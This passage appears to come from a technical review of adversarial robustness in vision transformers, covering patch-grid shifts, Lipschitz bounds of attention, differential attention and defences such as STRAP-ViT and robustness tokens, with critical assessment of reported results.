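The figures are the shares of correctly classified images that the attack moved into the chosen class. These adversarial patches are far larger than one image patch, which avoids much of the alignment problem. A 48-pixel square covers at least four complete 16-pixel image patches wherever it lands, a 64-pixel square at least nine, and an 80-pixel square at least sixteen. The attacker therefore always controls whole tokens, although their content varies with the offset. Shao also printed the patterns, photographed them beside real objects, and reports that they still worked. The experiment shows that alignment does not protect against a large sticker,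 but it does not show that a pattern the size of one image patch can work at every offset.

Swin was the easiest to attack, although Gu and colleagues had found it about as robust as convolutional networks against a single small adversarial patch. Shao attributes Swin's vulnerability to its greater reliance on low-level features. Its finer first grid may also help the attacker, because a pattern can align with a grid of 4×4-pixel patches in only 16 ways, compared with 256 for 16×16-pixel patches.

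### Moving the whole image

An attacker can also move the image relative to the patch grid instead of changing its pixel values. Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested 2,511 versions of each image, combining nine horizontal shifts, nine vertical shifts and 31 rotations. The shifts went up to 16 pixels in each direction and the rotations up to 30 degrees, with black filling the empty corners. They counted an image as robust only if the network classified every version correctly.

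All the networks lost accuracy. ViTs with 16-pixel patches did about as well as ResNets of similar size, but those with 32-pixel patches did much worse than comparable ResNets, even though the larger patches had gone with better results under PGD. The search moved in steps of four pixels, so it tried only a quarter of the possible horizontal offsets relative to either grid, and a finer search might have found more failures.

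*Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant* (Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues, 2023) explains why a fixed patch grid makes vision transformers sensitive to small shifts. A layer is shift-equivariant if shifting its input only shifts its output. Self-attention without position information has this property, but the patch stem does not, because a shift by anything other than a multiple of the patch width groups different pixels together. With 16-pixel patches, the same picture has 16 × 16 = 256 different sets of tokens, depending on its position relative to the grid.

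Their remedy lets the grid follow the picture. The network tries every offset m and keeps the one with the highest score,

m* = argmax over m of F(X⁽ᵐ⁾E)

where X⁽ᵐ⁾ holds the image patches cut at offset m, and F is a score, such as the tokens' total energy, that does not depend on their order. A shifted copy of the picture has the same candidates, so the network picks the same tokens again. Ding, Soselia and colleagues (2023), in *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers*, use a similar rule. They also replace the position vectors with a small convolution, because fixed position vectors would break the property as well.

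Ding and colleagues found that deliberately chosen shifts lower accuracy far more than random ones. A small ViT trained on ImageNet had 75.5% accuracy on unshifted images and 75.0% after random shifts of up to 15 pixels. When they tried 30 shifts per image and kept the worst, accuracy on 2,000 images fell to 53.8%. When they had to use the same shift for a whole batch of 64 images, accuracy was still 68.9%, so the most harmful shift differs from image to image. The modified network kept 76.2% accuracy under the worst of 30 shifts. It differs from the original in both its grid and its position information, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

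In Swin, the initial patch grid is only one source of sensitivity to small shifts, because the attention windows and the later merging of tokens also follow fixed grids. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues made all three adaptive, which raised the share of predictions that stayed the same between two shifts from 83.3% to 100% on CIFAR-10. The share was 96.3% without the adaptive patch grid, 95.6% without adaptive windows and 94.6% without adaptive merging.

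The perfect scores depend on circular shifts, in which pixels that leave the image on one side return on the other. Real movement brings new content into view at the edges, which can change the highest-scoring offset. With ordinary shifts on ImageNet, the adaptive design raised Swin's consistency from 92.4% to 93.2%, and three other transformers gained between 0.2 and 0.8 points. So in practice, a grid that moves with the image removes only a small part of the inconsistency.

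Stability under shifts is also weak evidence of robustness to faint changes in pixel values. Singla and colleagues' example of the white and black dots showed that enforcing shift-invariance can even bring two classes closer together. The adaptive grid may add another weakness. If two offsets have almost the same score, a faint perturbation could change which one is chosen and replace every token in the image at once. Such near-ties may be common, since neighbouring pixels in photographs are so similar.

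Averaging over several grids avoids this abrupt choice. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (Ercan, 2026) ran a trained network on four versions of each image, with the grid shifted by half a patch horizontally, vertically, in both directions or not at all, then realigned and averaged the outputs. This improved the labelling of individual pixels, depth estimation and the matching of points between images. On street scenes, the overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 52.9% to 53.5%, but averaging over ordinary whole-pixel shifts gave 53.2%, so about half of the gain did not require offsets chosen to fit the grid. Averaging the four sets of tokens before the transformer blocks, instead of the outputs afterwards, made the results much worse.

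Ercan measured accuracy on images that had not been attacked. An adversarial patch that fits one of the four grids exactly would cross the lines of the other three, which might weaken an attack that relies on a perfect fit. But an attacker who knows about the averaging could optimise against all four grids together. Croce and Hein's adversarial patches also fooled the plainly trained DeiT-S every time without being aligned to the grid.

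## How far attention can magnify a small change

The patch stem is linear, so a given perturbation moves a token by the same amount in every image. Self-attention's response to a shift in one token depends on where the other tokens lie, so the same small shift can leave the output almost unchanged in one image and change it greatly in another.

Researchers measure this sensitivity with the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if L is the smallest number that satisfies

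‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

for every pair of inputs x and y, where the bars denote Euclidean length. A local constant has to hold only close to one input. There it equals the most that the function's derivative can stretch any small change.

### Two tokens on a line

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that dot-product attention has no finite global Lipschitz constant. An example with two tokens, each a single number, shows why. Suppose the query, key and value maps leave the tokens unchanged, so the score of two tokens is their product. Let the first token be 0 and the second t.

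Both scores of the first token are then zero. It gives each token half of its attention, however large t is, and its output is t/2. Now move the first token from 0 to a small number ε. Its score with the second token becomes εt, which raises the weight on that token by about εt/4 and the output by t times as much. The first token's own value adds another ε/2, so the output moves by about

ε · (1/2 + t²/4)

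For t = 10 the change grows 25.5 times, and for t = 100 about 2,500 times. No constant can cover every t.

The term t²/4 is the variance of the two tokens under the attention weights. For any number of such one-number tokens, the output of token i responds to a change in token i at the rate

pᵢᵢ + Varᵢ(x) + pᵢᵢ · xᵢ · (xᵢ − mᵢ)

where pᵢⱼ is the weight that token i gives to token j, and mᵢ and Varᵢ are the mean and variance of all tokens under those weights. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, write out the derivative for tokens with many features, where a covariance matrix takes the place of the variance.

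The same layer can also suppress a change. If the first token is 1 and the second is 10, the first gives 99.99% of its attention to the second, and a small change in the first token changes its output by less than a hundredth as much. The large magnification factor applies only to small changes. As the first token rises from 0 to 0.1, its output rises from 5 to 7.3, but when the token reaches 1, the output is only about 10. The output is a weighted average of the two tokens, so it always stays between them.

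A change in one token reaches another token's output at the rate

pᵢⱼ · (1 + xᵢ · (xⱼ − mᵢ))

The effect of a small change in one image patch on other tokens scales with the attention weight that the patch receives. If an image patch receives 0.5% of the attention, a faint change to it has little effect elsewhere unless the token vectors are large or many image patches change together. An adversarial patch can have a larger effect by making its token receive most of the attention.

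Unlike attention weights, convolution filters stay the same for every image. Changing the input by δ therefore changes the output by the convolution of δ alone, so the Lipschitz constant depends only on the filters. This constant can be large, but a network of convolutions, ReLUs and batch normalisation with fixed statistics always has a finite global Lipschitz constant, while a network with dot-product attention may not have one.

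### Why the constant is finite for real images

Pixel values have a limited range, and so do the tokens that a linear stem computes from them. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that transformer inputs in general are always bounded in practice. Layer normalisation sets a tighter limit. In ViT-Base, it gives every token a length of about √768, or 28, before the learned scale and shift, so t in the two-token example could no longer grow.

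Normalisation can itself magnify changes, however, because it divides by the spread of the features, which may be small. Menon, Franco and Günnemann (2025) describe this problem in *LIPSHIFT* for a related layer that normalises groups of features. Implementations usually add about 10⁻⁶ to the variance to prevent division by zero, so the divisor can fall to about 0.001 and magnify a change up to about 1,000 times. Only a token whose features are nearly all equal would come close to this limit.

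Once the tokens are bounded, attention has a finite constant that one can estimate. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove that it grows at most with the square root of the number of tokens. For n tokens of length at most R, their bound for one head is

L ≤ √3 · ‖W_V‖ · √(‖A‖² · R⁴ · (4n + 1) + n)

where ‖W_V‖ is the largest stretch of the value map and ‖A‖ that of the query and key maps combined, including the division by √d. It is easy to see how a factor of √n can arise. If all n tokens give their whole attention to the same token, moving that token moves all n outputs equally, and together they change by √n times as much.

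With 197 tokens of length √768 and learned maps that don't lengthen any vector (‖W_V‖ = ‖A‖ = 1), the formula gives about 37,000. Yudin and colleagues improve the constant factor, which lowers this to about 22,000. Several heads together can have a slightly larger constant than one head. A bound in *Is Smoothness the Key to Robustness?* (2024) implies that the constant for 12 equally sensitive heads is at most √12, or about 3.5, times that of one head, multiplied by the norm of the map that combines them.

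Halving the width of the image patches quadruples the number of tokens, n, and so doubles the bound that grows with the square root of n. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found most networks with 16-pixel patches easier to fool with PGD attacks than those with 32-pixel patches, but the bound is weak evidence that the smaller patches are the cause. Castin and colleagues show that some set of tokens nearly reaches the bound, but their experiments used the language models BERT and GPT-2. For very long sequences, they also prove a different bound that does not depend on n.

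### What the softmax contributes

Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves that softmax shrinks any change in the attention scores to at most half its size, so softmax is not what makes attention unbounded. For example, if no score moves by more than 0.1, no attention weight moves by more than 0.05. The bound holds whether the change is measured by its largest entry, its Euclidean length or the total size of its entries. Many earlier analyses had assumed a factor of 1. Nair also added small random changes to the scores inside three sizes of ViT, using 100 images from each of two datasets, and never measured a factor above 1/2.

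This result does not cover how far the scores move when the image changes. In the two-token example with t = 10, a shift of ε in the first token changes a score by 10ε. The softmax reduces that to a change of 2.5ε in the weight, but the weight multiplies a value of 10, so the output moves by 25ε. Both factors of 10 come from the size of the tokens.

Yudin and colleagues go further and ask how the response depends on the weights that an image actually produces. If p₁ and p₂ are the two largest weights that a token assigns, the softmax magnifies a small change in that token's scores by at most

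p₁ · (1 − p₁ + p₂)

The table shows this for a token that attends to 196 image patches, including the results when an attacker raises one score by 5 (43%) or by 8 (94%).

| Attention weights | Limit on the softmax's response |
|---|---|
| All equal, 0.5% each | 0.005 |
| One at 43%, the others equal | 0.25 |
| One at 94%, the others equal | 0.06 |
| Two at 50% each | 0.50 |

A small input change barely moves the attention weights when attention is spread evenly or when one token receives nearly all of it. The effect is largest when a few tokens share most of the attention. This agrees with the weak gradients through the attention weights that Lovisotto and colleagues observed in trained transformers.

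The full bound for one head has two parts:

L ≤ ‖W_V‖ · (‖P‖ + 2 · ‖X‖² · ‖A‖ · s)

Here X is the table of tokens, P the table of attention weights, and s the largest softmax response among the tokens. The term with s covers changes in the weights, and ‖P‖ covers changes in the values. ‖P‖ is 1 when attention is uniform and rises to √n, about 14 for ViT-Base, when every token attends to the same one. Yudin and colleagues emphasise that concentrated attention can be stabilising, which is true of the weights. But the more tokens concentrate on the same image patch, the more directly a change to that patch affects them all. *PatchGuard* concludes instead that sparse attention is easier to attack. The two findings are compatible if they mainly concern different parts of this bound.

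In theory, the bound can grow faster with the number of tokens than the one from Castin and colleagues. But on 5,000 ImageNet images, it was much closer to the true sensitivity of the attention heads in ViT-Large, because real attention weights are rarely in the worst configuration.

Yudin and colleagues then used the formula as a training penalty, JaSMin, that pushes each token's attention towards one of the two stable extremes. They fine-tuned ViT-Base with and without the penalty on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and used no adversarial training.

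| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.1% | 27.5% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| With the penalty | 88.8% | 32.6% | 18.9% | 3.6% |

The penalty considerably lowered the measured Lipschitz constant of the network after its stem. Accuracy at 2/255 rose by 5 points under a four-step PGD, but by only 1.5 under AutoAttack. The softmax passes on almost no gradient at the stable extremes, so the penalty may partly have made gradient-based attacks harder without making the network much safer. A competing penalty, Specformer, limits the size of the query, key and value maps instead. It hardly changed the network's average Lipschitz constant, but its better version reached 3.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, nearly the same gain as the first penalty.

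### From a bound to an attack

A small Lipschitz constant can prove that a network is robust. Suppose that the score of the correct class exceeds every other score by at least m, and that L bounds how far the whole vector of scores can move. The difference between two scores then changes by at most √2 · L times the length of the perturbation, so no perturbation shorter than

R = m / (√2 · L)

can change the label. An l-infinity perturbation of 4/255 can have a Euclidean length of 6.1. To rule out all such perturbations in this way for an image with a margin of 10, L would have to be below about 1.2.

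But a large upper bound does not prove that an attack exists. The tokens that reach the bound may not come from any photograph, and the most magnified direction may not lead to another class. L also depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score doubles both L and m without changing any prediction or the perturbation needed to alter it.

Combining layers loosens the bound further. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026), a review, gives two basic rules for combining constants. They multiply when one function follows another and add when a network sums two functions. A residual step z + f(z), where f has constant 1, therefore gets a bound of 2. With that bound for each of its 24 residual steps, ViT-Base gets a total bound of 2²⁴, or about 17 million. The true value may be far lower. For example, if f(z) is −z/2, the step halves every change,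 but the rule gives a bound of 1.5. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb, 2026) notes that residual connections make tight bounds difficult, and that computing an exact constant is intractable for large networks in general.

These bounds therefore cannot establish whether a ViT is more robust than a ResNet. Networks with deliberately modified attention provide more direct evidence, because one can compare their predicted sensitivity with the result of an attack.

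### Subtracting one attention map from another

Differential attention is a variant meant to reduce the weight on irrelevant tokens. It computes two tables of attention weights, A₁ and A₂, from separate query and key maps, and subtracts part of one from the other:

output = (A₁ − λA₂) · V

The coefficient λ usually starts at 0.8, and training adjusts it. If the same noise affects both tables, the subtraction should remove some of it.

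Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, examine what it does to a deliberate perturbation. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the two tables with respect to the input, and θ the angle between them. The gradient of the difference has squared length

‖g₁‖² + λ²‖g₂‖² − 2λ · ‖g₁‖ · ‖g₂‖ · cos θ

If the gradients are equally long, subtraction with λ = 0.8 reduces sensitivity to 20% of the original when they point the same way and raises it to 180% when they point in opposite directions. Takahashi and colleagues argue that training encourages the gradients to oppose each other, because A₁ should rise where A₂ falls. Opposed gradients were dominant in their single-layer networks, and in a pre-trained model they were most frequent in the first layer.

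The subtraction can increase sensitivity even when the gradients do not point in opposite directions. When they are at right angles, the formula still gives 128%, and sensitivity falls only when cos θ is above 0.4. These percentages are relative to the sensitivity of the first table alone. The theory does not establish whether the result exceeds the sensitivity of a network trained with standard attention, because that network's gradients may be longer or shorter than g₁.

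In experiments, differential attention was easier to attack than standard attention when the network had a single attention layer. Takahashi and colleagues trained small transformers with each kind of attention on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, without adversarial training. Both faint perturbations and adversarial patches had a higher success rate against the differential version. This rate counts every image whose predicted label changes, including images the network had already misclassified. They also varied the starting value of λ on CIFAR-10 and attacked with a perturbation size of 1/255.

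| Starting value of λ | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 40.7% | 67.7% | 85.0% | 75.3% | 49.6% | 41.6% |

The results follow the formula up to λ = 0.8. Above that, the success rate falls by half, although the simplest reading of the formula predicts that opposed gradients do more harm as λ grows. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that the network cancels too much at these higher values. Because λ changes during training, its starting value may also affect what the two tables learn, not just how strongly the network subtracts one from the other.

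In tests with up to 12 differential layers, the attack success rate at 1/255 fell as layers were added, until the network resisted better than the standard transformer. This happened even though the average Lipschitz estimate per layer rose, meaning that the layers became more sensitive. At 4/255, both networks were highly vulnerable at every useful depth. Takahashi and colleagues estimated the Lipschitz constants with random noise, which rarely hits the worst direction, but the result still suggests that a network's robustness shouldn't be judged by the sensitivity of its individual layers.

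Their explanation is that each layer also cancels disturbances common to both tables. If cancellation shrinks a perturbation by a factor α and the layer can magnify it by L, then D layers magnify it by at most (αL)ᴰ, compared with L₀ᴰ for standard attention. They conclude that differential attention must become the more robust design beyond some depth. That does not follow if the factors are constant, because (αL)ᴰ is then smaller than L₀ᴰ either at every depth or at none. Which bound is smaller can change only if the factors change as the network gets deeper, and the theory doesn't predict how they change.

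Larger models show a smaller effect. Takahashi and colleagues compared CLIP with a version that uses differential attention. The differential version was consistently easier to fool on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, but the two were about equally easy to fool on ImageNet.

### Designs with a controlled constant

Another response is to build a transformer whose Lipschitz constant stays small enough for a certificate. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* proposes scoring two tokens by the distance between query and key instead of by their dot product, so that a very distant token receives almost no weight. In the two-token example, the weight on the second token would then shrink so quickly with t that the variance would approach zero instead of growing. This attention has a finite Lipschitz constant if the query and key maps are the same, but not for arbitrary maps.

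A finite constant can still be too large to be useful. Another variant, scaled cosine similarity attention, divides queries and keys by their lengths. Nair's improved bound for it contains the square of the number of tokens. For ViT-Base, that square is nearly 39,000.

Menon and colleagues avoid the difficulty by leaving attention out of their network, LipShiFT. The network instead shifts some of each token's features to neighbouring positions, which cannot magnify a change. They also replace the usual normalisation with one that subtracts the mean without dividing by the spread. In place of GELU, whose Lipschitz constant is about 1.12, they use an activation function whose constant is 1. Training widens the margin between classes relative to the network's Lipschitz constant.

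The next table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, which is the share of images that a network classifies correctly and for which the bound guarantees that no l2 perturbation of size up to 36/255 changes the classification. A perturbation of this size is small. Spread evenly over a 32 by 32 CIFAR image, it changes each value by about two thirds of a brightness step. CertViT is an earlier transformer with distance-based attention. CHORD LiResNet is a convolutional network that was also trained on artificially generated images, as was one version of LipShiFT.

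| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CertViT | 75.1% / 33.1% | 46.2% / 9.1% | 36.3% / 2.3% |
| LipShiFT | 71.8% / 63.2% | 43.3% / 34.1% | 36.2% / 28.1% |
| LipShiFT, with generated images | 73.6% / 65.2% | 44.5% / 35.8% | |
| CHORD LiResNet, with generated images | 87.0% / 78.1% | 62.1% / 50.1% | 48.4% / 37.0% |

LipShiFT certifies far more images than CertViT at similar clean accuracy. The gap cannot be due to attention alone, because CertViT certifies already trained networks, while LipShiFT trains for the certificate from the start. With the same number of parameters, the convolutional network beats LipShiFT on the CIFAR datasets by 13 to 18 points in clean accuracy and 13 to 14 points in certified accuracy, so certified robustness is still easier to obtain with convolutions.

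All of them are much less accurate on clean images. The ViT-Base that Yudin and colleagues fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 classified 91% of clean images correctly, about twice as many as LipShiFT. Pre-training on ImageNet helped it, but is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Under AutoAttack at 36/255, LipShiFT's accuracy was 65.0% on CIFAR-10 and 37.0% on CIFAR-100, only slightly above its certified accuracy.

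One step in LipShiFT's certificate is questionable. Training uses dropout, which switches off a random share of the features, and Menon and colleagues multiply the computed Lipschitz constant by the share that remains on, which they describe as an empirical compensation. If the network runs without dropout at test time, as is usual, nothing in it shrinks by that factor, and the true constant could be higher than the stated one. They tested dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.6, and the highest rate gave the worst clean accuracy and the best certified accuracy, which they attribute to this scaling. The AutoAttack results do not depend on the scaling.

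LipShiFT also shows why a lower Lipschitz constant doesn't always make a network more robust. On CIFAR-10, adding generated images to the training data raised the network's constant from 192 to 427, yet certified accuracy rose by 2 points. Larger margins evidently more than made up for the larger constant.

It is unclear whether a transformer with real attention could meet such limits without losing accuracy. Furuya and colleagues construct an attention layer that subtracts a small weighted average from each token instead of adding one. If the step is small enough, the layer cannot magnify a change in one token while the other tokens stay fixed. They prove that networks of such layers can approximate any function that obeys the same kind of limit. But an attacker can change all the image patches together, and the layer's magnification of changes in the other tokens is limited only by a finite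 constant that depends on the range of those tokens. The proof also does not establish whether training would find a good network.

### Where perturbations grow

Bounds apply equally to changes in every direction, but an attacker can choose the direction. In *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025) tracked actual perturbations through a ViT-Base with standard training. They altered each of 500 ImageNet images, five from each of 100 classes, until its final class token resembled that of a randomly chosen image from another class. They then compared the tokens of the original and altered images after every layer using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

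In the first three layers, the class tokens stayed very similar. They diverged gradually over the next six and sharply in the last three, where the altered image's class token also moved towards the target. The patch tokens followed a similar course. At first, 80% to 100% of them had a similarity above 0.8. In the middle layers, the MLP outputs diverged most, and in the last layers many attention outputs diverged too. Islam and colleagues consider the MLPs the most susceptible part overall. Individual features that became important only in the altered image also spread earlier and more widely through the MLPs than through the attention layers.

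These measurements show where the divergence occurs but don't quite measure magnification. Even at a cosine similarity of 0.8, the token has moved by at least 60% of its own length. The attack was designed to change the last layer, so the divergence had to be large there. Testing random noise of the same size on the same network would show how much of the growth is specific to an attack, and testing a convolutional network would show how much is specific to transformers. The experiment does suggest that attention is not the only amplifier, since the MLPs process each token separately and diverge earlier.

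The residual connections gave the most stable outputs in this study. In apparent contrast, *Towards Robust Vision Transformers*, a 2026 conference paper with almost the same title as the earlier work by Mao and colleagues, identifies the residual path as a major bottleneck that gives an attacker useful information. The paper examines the routes through adversarially trained ViTs with a method called gradient path masking.

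Both observations can follow from the same addition. The step z + f(z) has the derivative

I + J

where J is the derivative of f and I, the identity matrix, passes every change on unaltered. Going forward, this keeps much of the original token in the sum, so the altered and unaltered tokens remain similar. Going backward, it carries the gradient from the last layers towards the pixels even where the attention weights are so flat that J contributes almost nothing. An attacker can therefore still see which way to change the image.

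ResNets also have residual connections, so this weakness is not unique to attention. In a ViT, a perturbation cannot fool the classifier through the residual path alone, because only attention can carry it from the image patches to the class token.

### Attention maps after adversarial training

Adversarial training changes which image patches attention connects, an effect that bounds on how much an attention layer can magnify a change do not capture. *Towards Robust Vision Transformers* reports that adversarially trained ViTs rely more on global than on local relations between patches in their early layers. The paper suggests that ViTs may therefore be incompatible with hybrid designs that add the local bias of convolutional networks, and it proposes a two-stage form of adversarial training to reduce this conflict.

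The evidence on stems makes it doubtful that convolutions are generally incompatible with robustness in ViTs. Singh and colleagues made adversarially trained ViTs more robust by giving them a convolutional stem, and the most robust ViT on RobustBench has one. However, a stem processes local regions before the first attention layer, which can still attend to the whole image. Convolutions inside the early blocks might interfere more.

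In the last layers, attention comes to follow the objects in the image. Croce and Hein found this change in DeiT-S and a similar one in XCiT-S. XCiT has no attention weights between tokens, so they mapped the length of each token's key vector instead. In the plainly trained network, long keys marked meaningful parts of the image but also isolated patches at seemingly random positions. After adversarial training, the isolated points were gone, and different heads picked out complementary details. The same heads responded to the same features in three photographs of dogs. Croce and Hein compare the DeiT-S maps with those of models trained with DINO. The resemblance does not imply shared robustness, since the DINO model was the easiest to fool in the person-detection test by Cools and colleagues.

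The maps come from selected images, and nobody has shown that the change in them causes the gain in robustness. The change does fit the part of the Lipschitz bound that concerns the values. When most tokens attend to the same few image patches, ‖P‖ is large and altering one of those patches affects many tokens. In PatchGuard's tests on brain scans, an adversarially trained ViT-Base also spread its last-layer attention over more tokens than a normally trained one did. Within each network, wider attention was likewise associated with lower vulnerability.

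## Whether changing tokens or attention removes the weakness

If a defence changes one part of a vision transformer and attacks stop working, that part probably contributed to the vulnerability, provided the researchers optimised the perturbation again on the changed network. Almost any change may defeat a perturbation computed beforehand, since a one-pixel shift was enough to ruin the finished adversarial patches of Gu and colleagues.

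### Flattening the attention weights

The most direct test of attention is a defence that Gu and colleagues call smoothed attention. It divides the attention scores by a temperature T before the softmax:

softmax(QKᵀ / (T√d)) V

A temperature above 1 shrinks the differences between scores, which makes it harder for one token to take over the average. If 196 tokens start with equal scores and an attacker raises one of them by s, that token's weight becomes

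e^(s/T) / (e^(s/T) + 195)

At a temperature of 2, a token with a score advantage of 8 gets 22% of the attention instead of 94%, and one with an advantage of 5 gets 6% instead of 43%. The attacker would need an advantage of 16 to get back to 94%.

Dividing the attention scores by a temperature of 2 has the same effect as halving every query. A network trained with this temperature could cancel it by learning queries twice as large, so the temperature mainly limits a network that is already trained. Dividing the scores also flattens the attention that the network uses to find the object in a clean image.

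Gu and colleagues found that smoothing attention made DeiT harder to fool with an adversarial patch but hardly helped Swin. They plot these gains without giving exact figures. The contrast fits their view that global attention makes DeiT vulnerable. However, a temperature of 2 also has less effect in Swin's windows of 49 tokens than in DeiT's global attention. In a Swin window, a token that scores 8 above the others still gets 53% of the attention, down from 98%. Gu and colleagues do not state whether they optimised the adversarial patches again on the smoothed networks, and if they reused the old ones, the gain is weak evidence about attention.

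### Training for stable features

Guo, Stutz and Schiele (2023), in *Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers by Reducing Sensitivity to Patch Corruptions*, suspect that unstable attention also makes transformers fragile to accidental damage. To illustrate this, they altered a random 10% of the patches in one image and tested RVT, the robust transformer that Mao and colleagues designed. Adding strong noise to the patches lowered RVT's confidence in the correct class only from 63.8% to 61.3%. Replacing them with noise lowered it to less than 20%, and five steps of PGD on the same patches lowered it to 3.1%.

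Replacing patches with noise takes much less compute than PGD, so the training method uses noise. A small auxiliary network picks the 10% of image patches whose replacement would change the classifier's features most. The classifier learns to label the clean image correctly while keeping its features for that image close to its features for the damaged copy in every attention block. The two networks train against each other, much as the attack and the classifier do in adversarial training, but the auxiliary network decides only where the damage goes.

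The attention maps became much more stable. In one example, the average cosine similarity between the maps of the clean and the damaged image rose from 0.43 to 0.91. The gains in accuracy were smaller. The base version of FAN, a transformer that combines attention between tokens with attention between features, improved from 83.9% to 84.2% on ImageNet and from 39.6% to 41.1% on ImageNet-A. Its mean corruption error on artificially damaged images fell from 46.1% to 44.5%. When Guo and colleagues replaced random image patches during training, the error fell only to 45.6%, so most of the reduction came from choosing harmful patches.

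Guo's team also reports better results against Patch-Fool and PGD. They plot FAN's accuracy under Patch-Fool on a scale from 66% to 75%, so the gain must be less than ten points. The original attack left DeiT-S with only 6.3% accuracy, so Guo's team may have used a milder version. The defence lies entirely in the trained weights, so an ordinary gradient attack on the finished network already takes it into account. The experiment still does not isolate the effect of attention, because the training steadies the features in every block, which could in turn steady the attention maps.

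### Finding and transforming unusual tokens

*STRAP-ViT* leaves the weights alone and changes a few tokens between the patch stem and the first block. It starts from the observation that tokens covered by an adversarial patch have an unusual distribution of feature values. A softmax over a token's features turns them into positive numbers p that add up to one. The defence compares p with a reference distribution q from clean images, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

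JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

Here H is the entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution is spread. The divergence is zero when p and q are identical and reaches its maximum, log 2, when they do not overlap. The defence selects the tokens with the highest values, between two and eight of the 196, and passes each through a random sequence of up to three operations. One caps the token's length, one shrinks and shifts it, and one applies a softmax.

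The table gives accuracy on ImageNet for a ViT-Base. The GoogleAP attack makes one pattern for many images, LaVAN was designed to work away from the main object, and GDPA uses a second network to generate the pattern. The adversarial patches cover 3.2% or 5.0% of the image.

| Attack | 40 × 40 pixels, undefended | 40 × 40 pixels, defended | 50 × 50 pixels, undefended | 50 × 50 pixels, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
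| GoogleAP | 3.6% | 78.8% | 1.2% | 78.3% |
| LaVAN | 7.4% | 79.2% | 0.3% | 78.5% |
| GDPA | 31.9% | 77.2% | 12.9% | 76.1% |

The defence reduced accuracy on clean images only from 80.5% to 80.1%. It also restored accuracy for the DINOv2 model and on Caltech-101, a smaller collection of photographs.

The paper contains errors that make its figures hard to trust. It reports one top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct label is among the network's five best guesses, as 100.3%. The results for two, three and four adversarial patches made with an attack called RP2 are identical to those for a single GDPA patch. The paper's rule is to transform enough tokens to cover at least half of the adversarial patch, with two tokens given as an example, but two tokens cover at most 512 pixels, less than a third of a 40-by-40-pixel square.

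Even if the figures are right, they provide little evidence about attention. With a patch stem, an adversarial patch can enter the network only through the tokens it covers, so neutralising those tokens would stop it just as well in MLP-Mixer, which has no attention. The results mainly measure whether the defence can find those tokens.

*STRAP-ViT* did test its defence against an attacker who knew about it. The modified attack kept the adversarial patch's divergence below the highest value found in the clean image and optimised the pattern to survive all three operations. Accuracy then fell by at most 15% from the clean baseline. This is the most useful result in the paper, but it comes from one version of the attack and isn't broken down by dataset or size. The requirement that every affected token stay inconspicuous is also strict, and an attacker might do better with a looser one.

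### Secret tokens and very large activations

A transformer accepts sequences of different lengths, so a defender can also add tokens. Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025), in *Robustness Tokens*, added ten learned tokens to DINOv2 and left its weights unchanged. If f gives the network's features, r stands for the added tokens and x_adv is an attacked version of the image x, the training maximises

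cos(f([r, x]), f(x)) + cos(f([r, x_adv]), f(x))

where cos is the cosine similarity. The first term keeps the features of clean images as they were, and the second pulls those of attacked images back towards the clean ones. Training took fewer than 200 steps with eight images each.

Pulfer and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on the features and attacked ImageNet images with 30-step PGD and AutoAttack. The table gives accuracies for the versions of DINOv2 without register tokens, extra tokens that some versions learn in pre-training.

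| DINOv2 version | Clean, original | Clean, with added tokens | PGD, original | PGD, with added tokens | AutoAttack, with added tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80.0% | 78.5% | 0.0% | 31.9% | 29.5% |
| Base | 83.4% | 83.1% | 0.0% | 50.0% | 46.4% |
| Large | 85.5% | 84.2% | 0.3% | 62.9% | 60.1% |
| Giant | 85.2% | 85.6% | 0.3% | 63.1% | not tested |

These figures are not directly comparable with the worse ones reported for many adversarially trained networks, because Pulfer and colleagues computed every perturbation on the original network, without the added tokens. They call the attacks white-box because the attacker knows all the published weights, but in effect they transferred perturbations from one network to a slightly different one. Unlike adversarial training, the method never exposes the defended network to perturbations computed against it.

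The perturbations were also weaker than their limit of 8/255 allowed, because Pulfer and colleagues kept the signal-to-noise ratio of the PGD images at 40 decibels or more. This caps the root-mean-square change at 1% of the brightness range, or about 2.5/255. They acknowledge that an attacker might train similar tokens and use them to build a stronger attack, since the training is quick.

Pulfer and colleagues suggest that attacks exploit what other researchers call massive activations, a few feature values in large transformers that grow far larger than the rest and seem to act as a constant bias in the attention calculation. For one image, they recorded the largest value in each layer of three large ViTs. The attack made these values much smaller in DINOv2 and in OpenCLIP, a version of CLIP. The added tokens brought them back to normal in DINOv2 and raised them further in OpenCLIP. In DeiT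 III, a later version of DeiT, the attack instead increased the largest value, mainly in the last few layers.

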